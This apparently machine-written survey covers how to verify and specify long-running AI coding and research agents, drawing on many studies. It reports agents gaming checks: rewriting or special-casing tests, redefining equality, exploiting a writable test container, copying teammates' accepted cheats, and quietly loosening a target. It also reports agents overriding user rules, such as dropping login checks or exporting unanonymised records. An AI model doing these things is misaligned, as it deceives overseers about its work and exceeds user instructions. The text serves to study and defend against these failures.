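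At first, Claude was a poor evaluator. It would find real faults, decide they were minor and approve the work anyway, and it rarely tried unusual inputs. The engineer repeatedly read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. Even then, it missed bugs in parts of the application that it had not explored thoroughly. Anthropic concluded that making a separate evaluator sceptical is far easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

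When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the sprints and replaced the evaluation after each one with a single evaluation at the end. The generator still worked coherently for over two hours. The evaluator had become unnecessary overhead on tasks that the new model could do reliably alone, but it still helped on harder ones. In the music program, it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button did not record anything.

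All of this rests on a few builds that one engineer judged personally, without repeated runs. But developers can easily copy the method by removing one part of the harness at a time when a new model arrives and checking whether the results get worse.

### Locking and hiding the tests

Read-only tests take little effort to set up, and there is little reason to do without them. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known coding benchmarks without solving any tasks. It worked because the official verifiers ran their tests in a container that the agent's patch could modify, and then accepted the output.

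*ImpossibleBench* (2025) compared three levels of test access on tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so that any pass is a cheat. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing, but agents also did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Read-only tests restored performance on the ordinary versions and stopped agents from rewriting the tests, which was the main way Claude Opus 4.1 cheated. They did not stop agents from special-casing the test inputs or redefining equality so that every comparison succeeds.

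Combining the two is usually better. The agent gets some read-only tests, and the harness keeps others hidden that cover the same requirements with different inputs, like the held-out tests in SpecBench. Acceptance depends on the hidden tests.

Hidden tests can reject correct work when they check for requirements the agent was never given. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports OpenAI's audit of 138 problems from that benchmark, which experts had already screened for bad tests. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. Some tests accepted only one particular implementation, and others checked for behaviour that the task never mentioned. OpenAI had picked problems that its o3 model often failed, so the share among the rest is probably lower, but the 82 faulty problems alone are 16% of the benchmark.

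When a test fails correct work, an agent on a run of several days can spend hours on pointless rework, and the failure may give it a reason to look for a shortcut. Whoever writes a hidden test should be able to point to the sentence in the specification that the test checks.

Hidden tests also become less reliable with each retry, because a wrong attempt gets another chance to pass and the agent usually learns something from the verdict. The harness can report which requirement failed without revealing the input, and it can reserve a final set of tests to run once, when the agent says the work is finished. Hidden tests cannot detect a copied fix, so the Qwen team used a monitor for that.

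### Testing a verifier

A verifier is software, or a model with instructions, and can be as wrong as the work it judges. To test one, the user needs work known to be good and work known to be bad. It helps to have at least two different good solutions, because a check that compares everything with one reference will pass that reference but may fail other correct answers.

Mutation testing is a systematic way to produce bad work. Someone takes a correct program, makes one small change at a time, and runs the tests on each changed version, called a mutant. For the checkout, the mutants might apply a discount twice, skip the fraud check for gift cards, or treat yen as having two decimal places. The mutation score is

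mutants rejected / mutants that behave differently from the original

Mutants whose changes have no effect don't count. If the yen mutant passes the tests, the tests don't cover yen. Mutation testing would have caught this only if the original program handled yen correctly, so it finds gaps in the tests but not in the specification.

The number of bad examples needed to test a verifier depends on how rare false passes have to be. If a verifier rejects all n bad examples, we can be 95% confident that its false-pass rate on that kind of example is below roughly 3/n. Ten rejections out of ten are weak evidence, since a verifier that accepts a quarter of all bad work would still reject all ten about 6% of the time. Ruling out a false-pass rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 bad examples, all rejected.

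Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, built a research agent that tests verifiers without human help. It looks for improvements on open problems whose answers a program can check, and when it runs on its own it works in stages:

1. One agent picks a problem and writes a verifier, along with at least four calibration cases whose outcomes it knows.
2. A protected program that the agents can't edit runs the verifier on every case. Valid cases must get exactly the stated value, and the verifier must reject invalid ones or score them no better than the starting solution.
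3. Another agent tries to construct invalid solutions that the verifier accepts, and the protected program replays each one.
4. After the search, an agent that never sees the verifier writes its own checker from the problem statement and tests the winning solution.

In three runs, the verifiers rejected all 65 invalid solutions that agents constructed. The audit in the first run also found that the agent had set an outdated record as the one to beat. It had cited a code with 215 words when one with 223 was already public, so the system could have announced a known result as a discovery. All three runs tied the existing record.

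One of the three verifiers had a fault that every stage missed. The task was to find a network that sorts 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the agent had written the scoring range backwards. A poor network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The stages tested whether the verifier accepted the right solutions, but none tested whether better solutions scored higher. Ganesan, who had made the same mistake by hand on another task, recommends adding that test. Any score that steers an agent needs this test, including the progress measures discussed earlier.

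Calibration can also show how often a checker rejects valid results. For a search for planets in telescope data, Ganesan's final checker accepted 47 of 60 known candidates from one list and 30 of 49 known planets from another, so it misses between a fifth and two fifths of the real ones. It accepted none of 80 random fakes, which suggests a false-pass rate below about 4%, but only for random fakes. Agents had beaten two earlier versions of the checker with claims that were far from random. In one case the agent wrote in its notebook that "extra credit lies in uncapped single events" and submitted 240 of them. Ganesan found four such incidents across all the projects. In two of them the agents had described the exploit in their own reports, so reading an agent's notes is an easy check.

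Once the user knows a verifier's error rates, they can correct the results it reports, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) recommends for models that judge customer-service agents. Let p be the share of work that passes, a the share of good work that the verifier accepts and b the share of bad work that it accepts. The share of work that is really good is

(p − b) / (a − b)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of items, and calibration shows that it accepts 95% of good items and 80% of bad ones. Then only about 67% of the items are good.

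### How well agents write checks

Few users will write hundreds of checks, so agents write most of them. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do this on 291 requirements from real Python projects. For each requirement, the agent received the project's code and a reference implementation, and had to write checks and inputs to run them on. The researchers ran the checks on a correct version of the code, other versions that meet the requirement but differ elsewhere, and a faulty version that breaks only that requirement. Every faulty version had passed the project's own tests.

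Checks are faithful if they reject the faulty version and accept all the others.

| Agent | Rejected the faulty version | Rejected a valid version | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

Detection is 11 to 22 points higher than faithfulness because many checks test for things that aren't in the requirement. A team that counted only the bugs its tests caught would rank GPT-5.6 Sol well ahead of GLM-5.3, but the two models' checks are about equally trustworthy. Newer models would probably do better than these four.

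The agents tended to copy the reference implementation into their checks. On 100 of the tasks, Zhong and colleagues gave them the faulty version as the reference. Although the agents were instructed to follow the specification, the share of faithful checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 caught the fault in 33% of tasks, down from 66%. When its checks rejected the reference, it usually concluded that the checks were wrong, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol usually concluded that the code was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore kept catching faults, but it also rejected the correct version in 29% of tasks, up from 4%.

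An agent that writes its tests after its code has much the same problem, because its own code becomes the reference. An obvious remedy is to have another agent write the checks from the specification before any code exists.

Veritas, a harness for writing verifiers, works roughly that way. Its agent sees the task and the starting environment but no solution. The agent also gets a list of the evidence that the verifier will have, a library of domain rules (such as airline policies), and nine principles for writing checks. Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared Veritas's verdicts with those of official verifiers that they had first tested. In one test, a form of mutation testing, they deleted a single check from the official verifier and confirmed that some candidate solution revealed that the check was missing.

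When all the harnesses used GLM-5.2, Veritas agreed with the official verdicts more closely than seven others on all four benchmarks scored by running the work. On customer-service tasks, its κ (agreement beyond chance) was 0.79, while the others ranged from 0.16 to 0.73. Missing verdicts counted as wrong. With GPT-5.6 Sol, however, OpenAI's Codex did better than Veritas on the three benchmarks that could be compared. Each setup ran only once.

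The verifiers that Veritas wrote erred mostly by rejecting correct solutions. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Writing checks without seeing the code avoids copying its faults, but someone should run at least one known good solution through such a verifier before an agent starts work against it.

The nine principles mattered more than the extra information. Without them, κ on the customer-service tasks fell from 0.79 to 0.25, well below the 0.56 that the same agent reached with no help at all, because it used the extra information to write more demands. Several of the principles and rules suit anyone who writes checks:

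- Check the outcomes that the task requires and leave the implementation open.
- Make each comparison as loose as possible while it still separates right from wrong.
- Make sure that doing nothing fails, and that merely claiming success fails too.
- If no available evidence can show whether the work meets a requirement, list the requirement as unchecked.

### Whether a model can check its own kind

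In many harnesses the evaluator is the same model as the worker. The strongest objection to this, from *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026), is that using one model to judge another is circular, and that neither a better model nor calibration can fix this. *Pramana* (2026) makes the related argument that measuring a judge takes either the right answers or a stronger judge, which also needs measuring.

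Models tend to make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) cites a study of over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. (On a question with four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time.) Shared mistakes limit how much a second reviewer can add. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, together they would miss 4% if their misses were independent, but 12% if the second missed 60% of what the first missed.

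The best evidence on the other side comes from *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026). A model made ten attempts at each of about 1,300 workplace tasks, such as writing reports and building spreadsheets, and then copies of the same model checked the attempts. One copy looked for points on which the attempts disagreed and settled them from the source files. Another challenged the points on which they all agreed. A third, starting with an empty context, read both sets of findings, chose the best attempt and corrected it.

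This raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score over five benchmarks from 47.2 to 53.4 and Claude Opus 4.8's from 49.6 to 56.1. Taking a majority vote over the same ten attempts gained less than one point. The baseline is a single attempt, so the method takes ten times as much work, plus the checking.

The same model can find its own errors because checking is a different task from doing the work. In one of the team's examples, the task is to report a company's revenue for 2025. Two attempts took 100 million from a draft, and a third took 120 million from the final report. Because the attempts disagreed, the checker had a specific question that none of them had faced, and it found the answer in the version history. All three attempts had also labelled the figure as dollars when the source was in euros, and the copy of the model that challenged points of agreement found this by looking at the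 source. A checker can also focus on a single claim and use a list of typical mistakes from earlier tasks.

Agreement among attempts was a poor guide to correctness. On one benchmark, 34% of the values that all ten Opus 4.8 attempts agreed on were wrong. Picking the best attempt gained 6.1 points on tasks where the attempts disagreed and only 0.6 where they gave the same answer. In about 70% of the cases where the challenger left a shared error uncorrected, it had checked an earlier step that was correct and missed the mistake in a later one.

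The objection is right about a model that only reads another model's answer, but much weaker for one that can open the source files. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges without the source documents reached a balanced accuracy of at most 0.587, where 0.5 is guessing, while judges of every tier with the documents reached at least 0.775. Testing a judge doesn't require a stronger judge if the test uses a deliberately broken program, which is known to be wrong because somebody broke it.

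A model from another developer may help with the shared errors, though the evidence is thin. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh sessions of the same model found 42.7% of them, while one such session plus one of GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two sessions of GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than the original model. The study is small, and its only author could not confirm that all the same-model records were unedited.

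### When other agents see the verdict

Most long runs now involve several agents that share files, and a verdict recorded in those files affects the agents that read it. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem from ImpossibleBench in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not finish. Teammates shared a record of the code they had submitted, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

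The table shows results for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from several of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
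| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record cheated, nearly all after seeing the word "rejected", because the rejected code still showed them how to get past the faulty test.

The way the rules were described could prompt the first instance of cheating. When the instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated in teams with an empty record. A specification should therefore state that the visible tests are an aid and that acceptance depends on the written requirements.

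The effect varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and never cheated. All the OpenAI models that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing one. Honest code could never pass in these tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so teams with solvable tasks would presumably have fewer cheats to copy.

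Vaid recommends that a harness label work "accepted" only after it passes hidden tests, and that the team receive warnings from honest agents before the label is applied. Starting new sessions also seems to reduce cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

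Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop the copying. Removing them would conflict with the earlier advice to record failed approaches so that later sessions don't repeat them. A reasonable compromise is to keep a sentence on what the agent tried and why the verifier rejected it, and to move the code where the other agents can't read it.

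## When the objective changes during the run

The checks described so far assume that the objective stays the same, but it may change on a run of several days. Suppose the user of the checkout agent comes back on the third morning to find that latency is 145 milliseconds and every check passes. The agent has also added a line to the progress file changing the target from 120 to 150 milliseconds, with the explanation that the payment provider's response time makes 120 impossible. The agent may have discovered something the user needed to know, or it may have failed to reach 120 and relaxed the target.

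### Drift and what resembles it

Goal drift is a gradual, unauthorised change in the objective an agent acts on. Three other events can produce similar work, and each needs a different response.

| What happened | In the checkout example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Goal drift | The agent can still read the target, but over 40 sessions it turns to tidying the code | Comparing its current work with the original objective |
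| Forgetting | A compaction dropped the rule that the fraud check must stay on | Storing rules outside the text that the harness summarises |
| Misreading | From the first session, the agent took 120 milliseconds to mean the average | Having the agent restate the target before it starts |
| Justified revision | The agent showed that the target was out of reach, and the user approved a new one | Recording the evidence and the approval |

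*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, also distinguishes drift from declining accuracy, in which the agent pursues the right objective but makes more mistakes.

*Governance Decay* (2026) studies agents that lose a rule because a compaction summary omits it. This differs from a rule that is still in a long context but gets less of the model's attention. An attacker can plant text that makes the omission more likely. The paper proposes Constraint Pinning, which preserves the constraints through each compaction. This can't fully prevent drift, because in most of the experiments below the agents could still read their goal.

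Goal drift is hard to distinguish from legitimate adaptation, because an agent on a long task has to set subgoals and change them as it learns. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed several measures of goal drift but have no standard one. Telling drift from a sensible change of priorities, such as a response to new intelligence, remains an open problem.

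### Why the finished work can't settle it

*Argus* (2026), a report on a system for long research tasks, notes that an agent that abandons its target may have found that the target was wrong, or may have failed and then rationalised the failure. The final product can be the same in both cases. In the checkout example, both histories end with the same code running at 145 milliseconds, so no verifier of the end result can tell them apart.

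The run's log helps because it shows whether anyone approved the change and what the agent measured beforehand. But an agent that fails for two days and then looks for an excuse may find a true one. Whether the reason is true matters more to the user than why the agent looked for it. Anyone can check the reason in this case by timing the payment provider without the shop's own code.

### The first measurement

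*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway et al., 2025) reports the first systematic measurement of goal drift. Each agent managed the investments of a fictional fund. Its instructions gave it one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it held. It also received emails and news articles containing arguments for the opposite goal, profit, but no orders to pursue it. Every stock served only one of the two goals, so the researchers could tell from the agent's purchases which goal it was actually pursuing.

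The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal when it is not under pressure, minus the share it invests that way when it is. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. Under 30 rounds of pressure, four then-current models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was profit. Adding a few sentences that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only" goal and told it to ignore the other one reduced drift significantly in every case.

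The researchers then made the task harder by having the agent pursue profit first, as a means to an end, and return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but after 64 rounds, with pressure added, it mostly failed to sell those it already held and scored 0.72 for drift through inaction. Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action, so checking only an agent's new actions can miss what it has failed to do.

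Arike's team tested several explanations for the drift. When they replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length, drift was much lower for most models, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they filled the phase with examples of the agent giving meaningless replies, drift rose with the number of examples, though the team calls this result only suggestive. The agents seem to have continued the pattern of their own earlier behavior. Drift no longer grew with the length of the first phase when the team emptied the context window at the switch but kept the portfolio, which gives users a reason to start a fresh session whenever the objective changes.

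### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

These models are several generations old. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None drifted beyond small fluctuations under 30 rounds of pressure.

The team then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it take over for ten rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Versions that reason before answering did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a harder test, the inherited record included a 32-round first phase with a different goal, and only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten rounds. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money to suit it, but kept the old holdings.

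A harness that gives routine sessions to a cheaper model creates the same situation, since the stronger model later continues from the cheaper one's record. But the experiment probably overstates the danger. The main takeover test used the record of a single GPT-4o mini run. In a second setting, where agents set the order of a queue of emergency patients, most models recovered fully after taking over from the earlier record.

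Some of the apparent drift came from the specification. GPT-5 mini returned fully to its goal only when the instructions included a sentence requiring the whole budget, including stocks the fund already held, to serve that goal. Without that sentence, the agent could arguably keep the old stocks and still follow its instructions.

Menon's team also tested changes that the user does want. After 15 rounds, the team replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with the emissions goal without mentioning the change in the conversation. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. A user who edits the objective file halfway through a run should therefore also tell the agent what has changed.

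### Drift towards what the model prefers

Goal drift can make an agent's behaviour safer. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and one standing rule, and put comments opposing the rule in the code. In one version, the rule was to save time by relying on a stored login instead of checking it again before sensitive operations. GPT-5 mini followed this rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it kept following the rule.

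GPT-5 mini had no authority to drop the user's rule, even though many engineers would agree with the model about the logins. The user may have had a good reason that the agent couldn't see. Anyone who can write comments in the code could also invent a security concern to turn an agent away from legitimate instructions. Another model, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted the other way and exported customer records without anonymising them after reading arguments in comments that the details were useful. The codebases were small, and each condition had only ten runs.

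### Losing the goal and losing what it refers to

Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, argues that drift covers at least two kinds of failure. In commitment drift, the intention is missing from the agent's later contexts. The remedy is to store the plan outside the model and have ordinary code consult it. In binding drift, the agent still has the intention but applies it to the wrong object. For example, an agent trying to speed up the payment call might work on the wrong one of two similarly named functions. The remedy is to keep each goal next to the exact object it concerns.

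Arjmandi built an agent that plays puzzle games and has two remedies that can be switched off separately. When he turned off the stored plan, the share of steps on which the agent abandoned the plan rose from 0.00 to 1.00, while binding errors stayed at zero. Turning off the other remedy changed neither figure, because ordinary code already ensured that each action reached the right object.

The evidence is thin. The main result comes from one game with three runs per condition, one of which gave no usable figure, and the agents completed no levels in 52 runs. With the stored plan switched off, the system still made a plan and scored the agent against it, but did not show it to the agent. An agent will depart from a plan it has never seen, so the design nearly guarantees the jump to 1.00. The distinction is still useful for writing specifications, since reminding an agent of the goal won't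 help if it has the wrong function in mind.

### Specifications that arrive in pieces

Users often change the objective as they work out what they want during a project. Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When the Specification Emerges*, measured how much this harms the agent's work. They took 20 recent machine-learning papers and broke the methods into a total of 371 components that could be checked in code. For each paper, they wrote a script of about 60 requests that began with a vague idea and ended with the published method. Claude Code and Codex each built every method twice, once from the script and once from the complete paper in a single prompt.

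A language model scored each component from 0 (absent) to 4 (faithful), and its scores agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 120. The researchers also measured reuse, the share of the functions offered by earlier modules that later code actually uses. The combined score is

½ × (mean component score / 4) + ½ × reuse

| Agent and specification | Mean component score | Reuse | Combined |
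|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, gradual | 2.72 | 0.149 | 0.414 |
| Claude Code, complete | 3.03 | 0.303 | 0.530 |
| Codex, gradual | 3.24 | 0.148 | 0.479 |
| Codex, complete | 3.25 | 0.289 | 0.550 |

Yan and colleagues call the loss SLUMP, for "faithfulness loss under emergent specification". The complete specification gave the better result for 16 of the 20 papers with Claude Code and 14 with Codex. With both agents, reuse halved when the requests came gradually. In one project, the agent correctly built a module with three linked updates, then bypassed it when assembling the final model and left out one of the updates. The share of tests that passed hardly correlated with the combined score, so the agents' own tests would not have revealed the loss.

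Gradual disclosure may not account for the whole gap, because the scripts stated only about two thirds of the components explicitly. An agent could at least partly infer nearly all the rest, but the agents with the complete paper didn't have to. Codex's component scores barely changed, though, so the missing detail can't have hurt it much.

The team also tested a remedy called ProjectGuard. It stores a record of design decisions and a map of the code outside the model, and uses both to brief the agent before each request. On Claude Code, it closed 90% of the gap in component scores, and the number of fully faithful components rose from 118 to 181. A user without such a tool could probably get some of the benefit by writing the settled design into one specification and having a fresh agent compare the code with it.

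### Research agents that shrink the objective

In research, an objective can also shrink at several stages without any single step looking wrong. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a linked sequence in which the plan simplifies the objective, the evaluation measures the simplified version, and the review checks whether the write-up is consistent instead of whether the measurements address the original objective.

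One example comes from an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist, an early automated research system. The system had to make neural network training more energy-efficient by reducing computation while maintaining accuracy. Its new training schedule increased both accuracy and computation. The manuscript still reported improved training efficiency, with accuracy as the main evidence. A reviewer who read only the manuscript would have found the methods and results consistent.

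*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws on four attempts at autonomous research, calls a related failure "implementation drift". When an agent ran into technical trouble, it replaced the proposed method with a simpler, more familiar one. One agent was supposed to combine two specific techniques, but after its training run timed out with 1% of the steps done, it rewrote the program around a standard method. The agents sometimes treated slow training as an error to fix.

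The systems in both accounts are old now, but the remedy doesn't depend on the model. Before the work starts, someone should write down the measurement for each part of the objective (here, energy used and accuracy). The reviewer should then judge the results against that original list, not the agent's plan.

### Keeping the objective fixed

The usual solution is to keep the objective fixed and show it to the agent throughout the run, for example in the project brief that the harness gives the model in every session. Any text the agent rereads has to be short. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports that token limits kept interrupting long sessions until the team cut what the agent reread at each turn and added a compact summary of the project.

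A more active method uses a second agent to watch the first and intervene when it strays. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a steering agent for agents that answer questions by searching the web. They define drift as a temporary subgoal replacing the overall goal. In one example, an agent finds the actress it needs to identify and then runs three more searches on the same film.

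At each update, the steering agent first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement to estimate how much an intervention could change the outcome. It then reasons at length and writes guidance for the working agent only if the estimate is high enough. The team trained both stages by intervening at many points in earlier runs and comparing the final results with those of runs left alone.

The table shows the change in average score on seven sets of questions, from a baseline of 42.7 out of 100. The same model supplied the supervision in every case.

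| Type of supervision | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| A plan before the work | +1.0 | +3.2 |
| A check after the work | −1.1 | +2.2 |
| Steering during the work | +1.8 | +6.7 |

Supervision by an untrained model could do harm. In a team of five agents, an untrained supervisor lowered the score by 1.0 point when it intervened on about a quarter of the agents' turns, and by 7.1 points when it had to intervene at every handover. A trained supervisor raised the score by 3.9 and 5.3 points, respectively. So a second agent told to keep the first on track may not improve the work.

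The models were small, and the tasks took about six turns each, far shorter than a run of several days. Searching again for a known fact is also closer to inefficiency than to a changed objective. The more basic limit is that a steering agent judges the work against the goal it has been given. If the payment provider really does need 130 milliseconds, the steering agent will keep sending the checkout agent back to try for 120.

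Agents can also be too slow to change course. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), experts judged the agents' first hypotheses cogent and interesting, but when the evidence disproved them, the agents struggled to find new approaches. After its first bold experiment failed, the agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* made only small changes until a person intervened.

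### Allowing revision under rules

Argus takes the opposite approach and lets the objective change if the change passes a check. Four roles, all played by language models, share the work. The Manager holds the objective and decides when the project moves to its next stage, the Planner divides the work into tasks, the Engineer does them, and the Reviewer inspects the results. They work under a contract

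K = (ι, o, c, v)

where ι is the user's standing intent, o the current objective, c the known constraints and v the verification criteria. The intent must stay the same while evidence may refine the other three. The table shows who can change what.

| Part | Who may change it | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Standing intent | None of the four roles | The project must preserve it |
| Current objective and precisely worded clauses | The Manager, with recorded authority | A confirmation that names exactly the clauses to be changed, without which the system refuses |
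| Explanations of what the user meant, exclusions and noted ambiguities | The Manager | No confirmation |
| Checklist for each stage | The Planner | Feedback from the Reviewer, but not its approval |

A change of objective needs evidence that the old objective or route was unreachable or wrongly specified. The system also records the reason, so that later sessions inherit it along with the change. *Argus* lists three common obstacles to this in long runs: compaction destroys the evidence, the agent that did the work also approves the change, or nobody keeps the failed attempts that would show the target is unreachable.

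The report also gives a formula for what a reviewer adds. Let p be the share of proposals that are right, α the share of right proposals that the reviewer accepts, and β the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of accepted proposals that are right is

αp / (αp + β(1 − p))

Suppose a quarter of proposed revisions are justified and the reviewer accepts 90% of those. If the reviewer reads only the agent's explanation and accepts half of the unjustified revisions, 38% of the accepted revisions are justified. If it repeats the measurement and accepts only 5% of the unjustified ones, 86% of the accepted revisions are justified.

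In one project under these rules, Argus was looking for a method to reduce the false statements that models make about images. Within 12 hours, it rejected seven attempts that couldn't be reproduced or had no effect. The Planner then proposed turning the project into an audit of why such methods fail, and the Manager approved. The Engineer tested five methods on three benchmarks, and the Reviewer tied the paper's claims to the 4,500 scored results.

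The seven recorded failures make this look like an honest change of direction. Whether it was the right one depends on what the user wanted, because the project produced a publishable finding instead of a method that works. Language models in separate roles proposed and approved the change, so the project depended on a model's reading of the user's intent.

The rules can also lock in decisions that should stay open to change. In one internal case, the Planner's task required a particular technical route. The Reviewer later found a more direct one but had no power to change the task, so the earlier, less informed decision stood. *Argus* concludes that limits on authority and on irreversible actions should be hard to change, but that any role with evidence against a technical choice should be able to reopen it.

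### What Argus's results show

On SWE-bench Pro, Argus solved about 78% of tasks, while GitHub Copilot, using the same model (GPT-5.5) without Argus, solved about 59%. Argus used 1.41 times as many tokens. The Reviewer sent back work on 43 of the 731 tasks, and 34 of those then passed the official tests. Argus reported another 35 tasks as blocked instead of claiming to have finished them. It also took six research projects to a finished manuscript, returning to an earlier stage 16 times, though no outside experts reviewed the papers.

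These results don't isolate the effect of the contract, because Argus also adds planning, review and stored experience, and the team didn't run a version without the contract. SWE-bench Pro is a poor test of the contract because each task has a fixed objective and fixed tests, which leave little to revise. The evidence that the rules lead to good revisions therefore consists of cases described by Argus's developers. They acknowledge that a Manager can still approve a badly framed trade-off and that the recorded intent can omit something the user never stated.

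### When to allow a change, and who approves it

How freely an agent should be allowed to revise its objective depends mostly on how well the user can define success at the start. The checkout agent has a numerical target and a benchmark, so nearly every change to the target deserves suspicion. A mathematician exploring an open problem may not know which theorem is worth proving until the first attempts have failed, and an agent held to the original statement could waste days. Many tasks combine both situations, so a user might fix the purpose, the constraints and the final acceptance test, and leave the route and the intermediate targets open.

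The user is usually away when a change to the objective needs approval. If only the user can approve it, the agent may lose a night's work waiting. If another model can approve it, the work continues, but both models may share the same mistaken idea of what the user wanted. The specification can set in advance who approves which changes. For example, it might let another agent approve a change of method but require the user to approve a change of target. While waiting for approval, the agent can keep working on whatever both versions of the objective require.

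### Whether a new criterion is better or only looser

A new criterion is looser if it accepts everything the old one did and more. A stricter criterion accepts only part of what the old one did, so it can't turn failed work into a success and is less risky to approve. In Argus's mathematics project, for example, the Planner proposed raising the standard from collecting observations to producing a proof.

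But loosening a criterion can also improve it. The grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…" needed loosening. Whether a change is justified therefore doesn't depend on whether it loosens or tightens the criterion. The reason for the change has to be one that a person or another agent can check without relying on the agent's own work.

The reason should also determine the size of the change. If the provider alone takes 130 milliseconds at the 95th percentile, a checkout that waits for its answer can't be faster. That supports a target somewhat above 130, but not 150 in particular, which may just be the nearest round number above what the agent achieved. The higher target is also justified only if the checkout has to wait for the provider. The shop might confirm the order first and contact the provider afterwards, and only the user can decide whether that is acceptable.

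Repeated failure is weaker evidence than a measurement like this. An agent that succeeds on one attempt in five will fail twelve times in a row about 7% of the time, even if the attempts are independent. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so twelve failures may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) proposes an automatic version of this judgement for research agents. One loop compares each search or experiment with the original question and flags any whose similarity falls below a threshold. A second loop checks whether accumulated evidence shows that the question was badly posed, or whether the new question merely matches what the agent is already doing. The first loop will also flag good changes of direction, so a flag alone doesn't show that the agent has gone wrong.

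If the user approves a looser target, the harness should keep reporting the original target next to the new one. A one-line report such as "145 milliseconds, original target 120, approved target 150" lets the user reconsider if someone later finds a faster provider.

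## One specification worked through

Suppose the user of the checkout agent rewrites the whole objective before the next run. OpenAI's guide to goals in Codex, the source of this example, is a good starting point. The 95th-percentile (p95) latency is 180 milliseconds, and the target is again 120.

### The six parts of a goal

The short version of the goal is "Reduce p95 checkout latency below 120 ms without regressing correctness tests". OpenAI considers it workable but sparse, and recommends that a goal specify six things.

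| Part | What it settles | In OpenAI's stronger checkout goal |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What is true when the work is done | p95 latency is below 120 ms |
| Verification surface | What proves it | The checkout benchmark |
| Constraints | What must not get worse | The correctness tests pass |
| Boundaries | What the agent may use | Only the checkout service, the benchmark's data and the related tests |
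| Iteration policy | How the agent chooses its next attempt | It records each change, the benchmark result and the next best experiment |
| Blocked stop condition | When to give up, and what to report | If the benchmark can't run or no valid path remains, it reports its attempts, the evidence, the obstacle and the input it needs |

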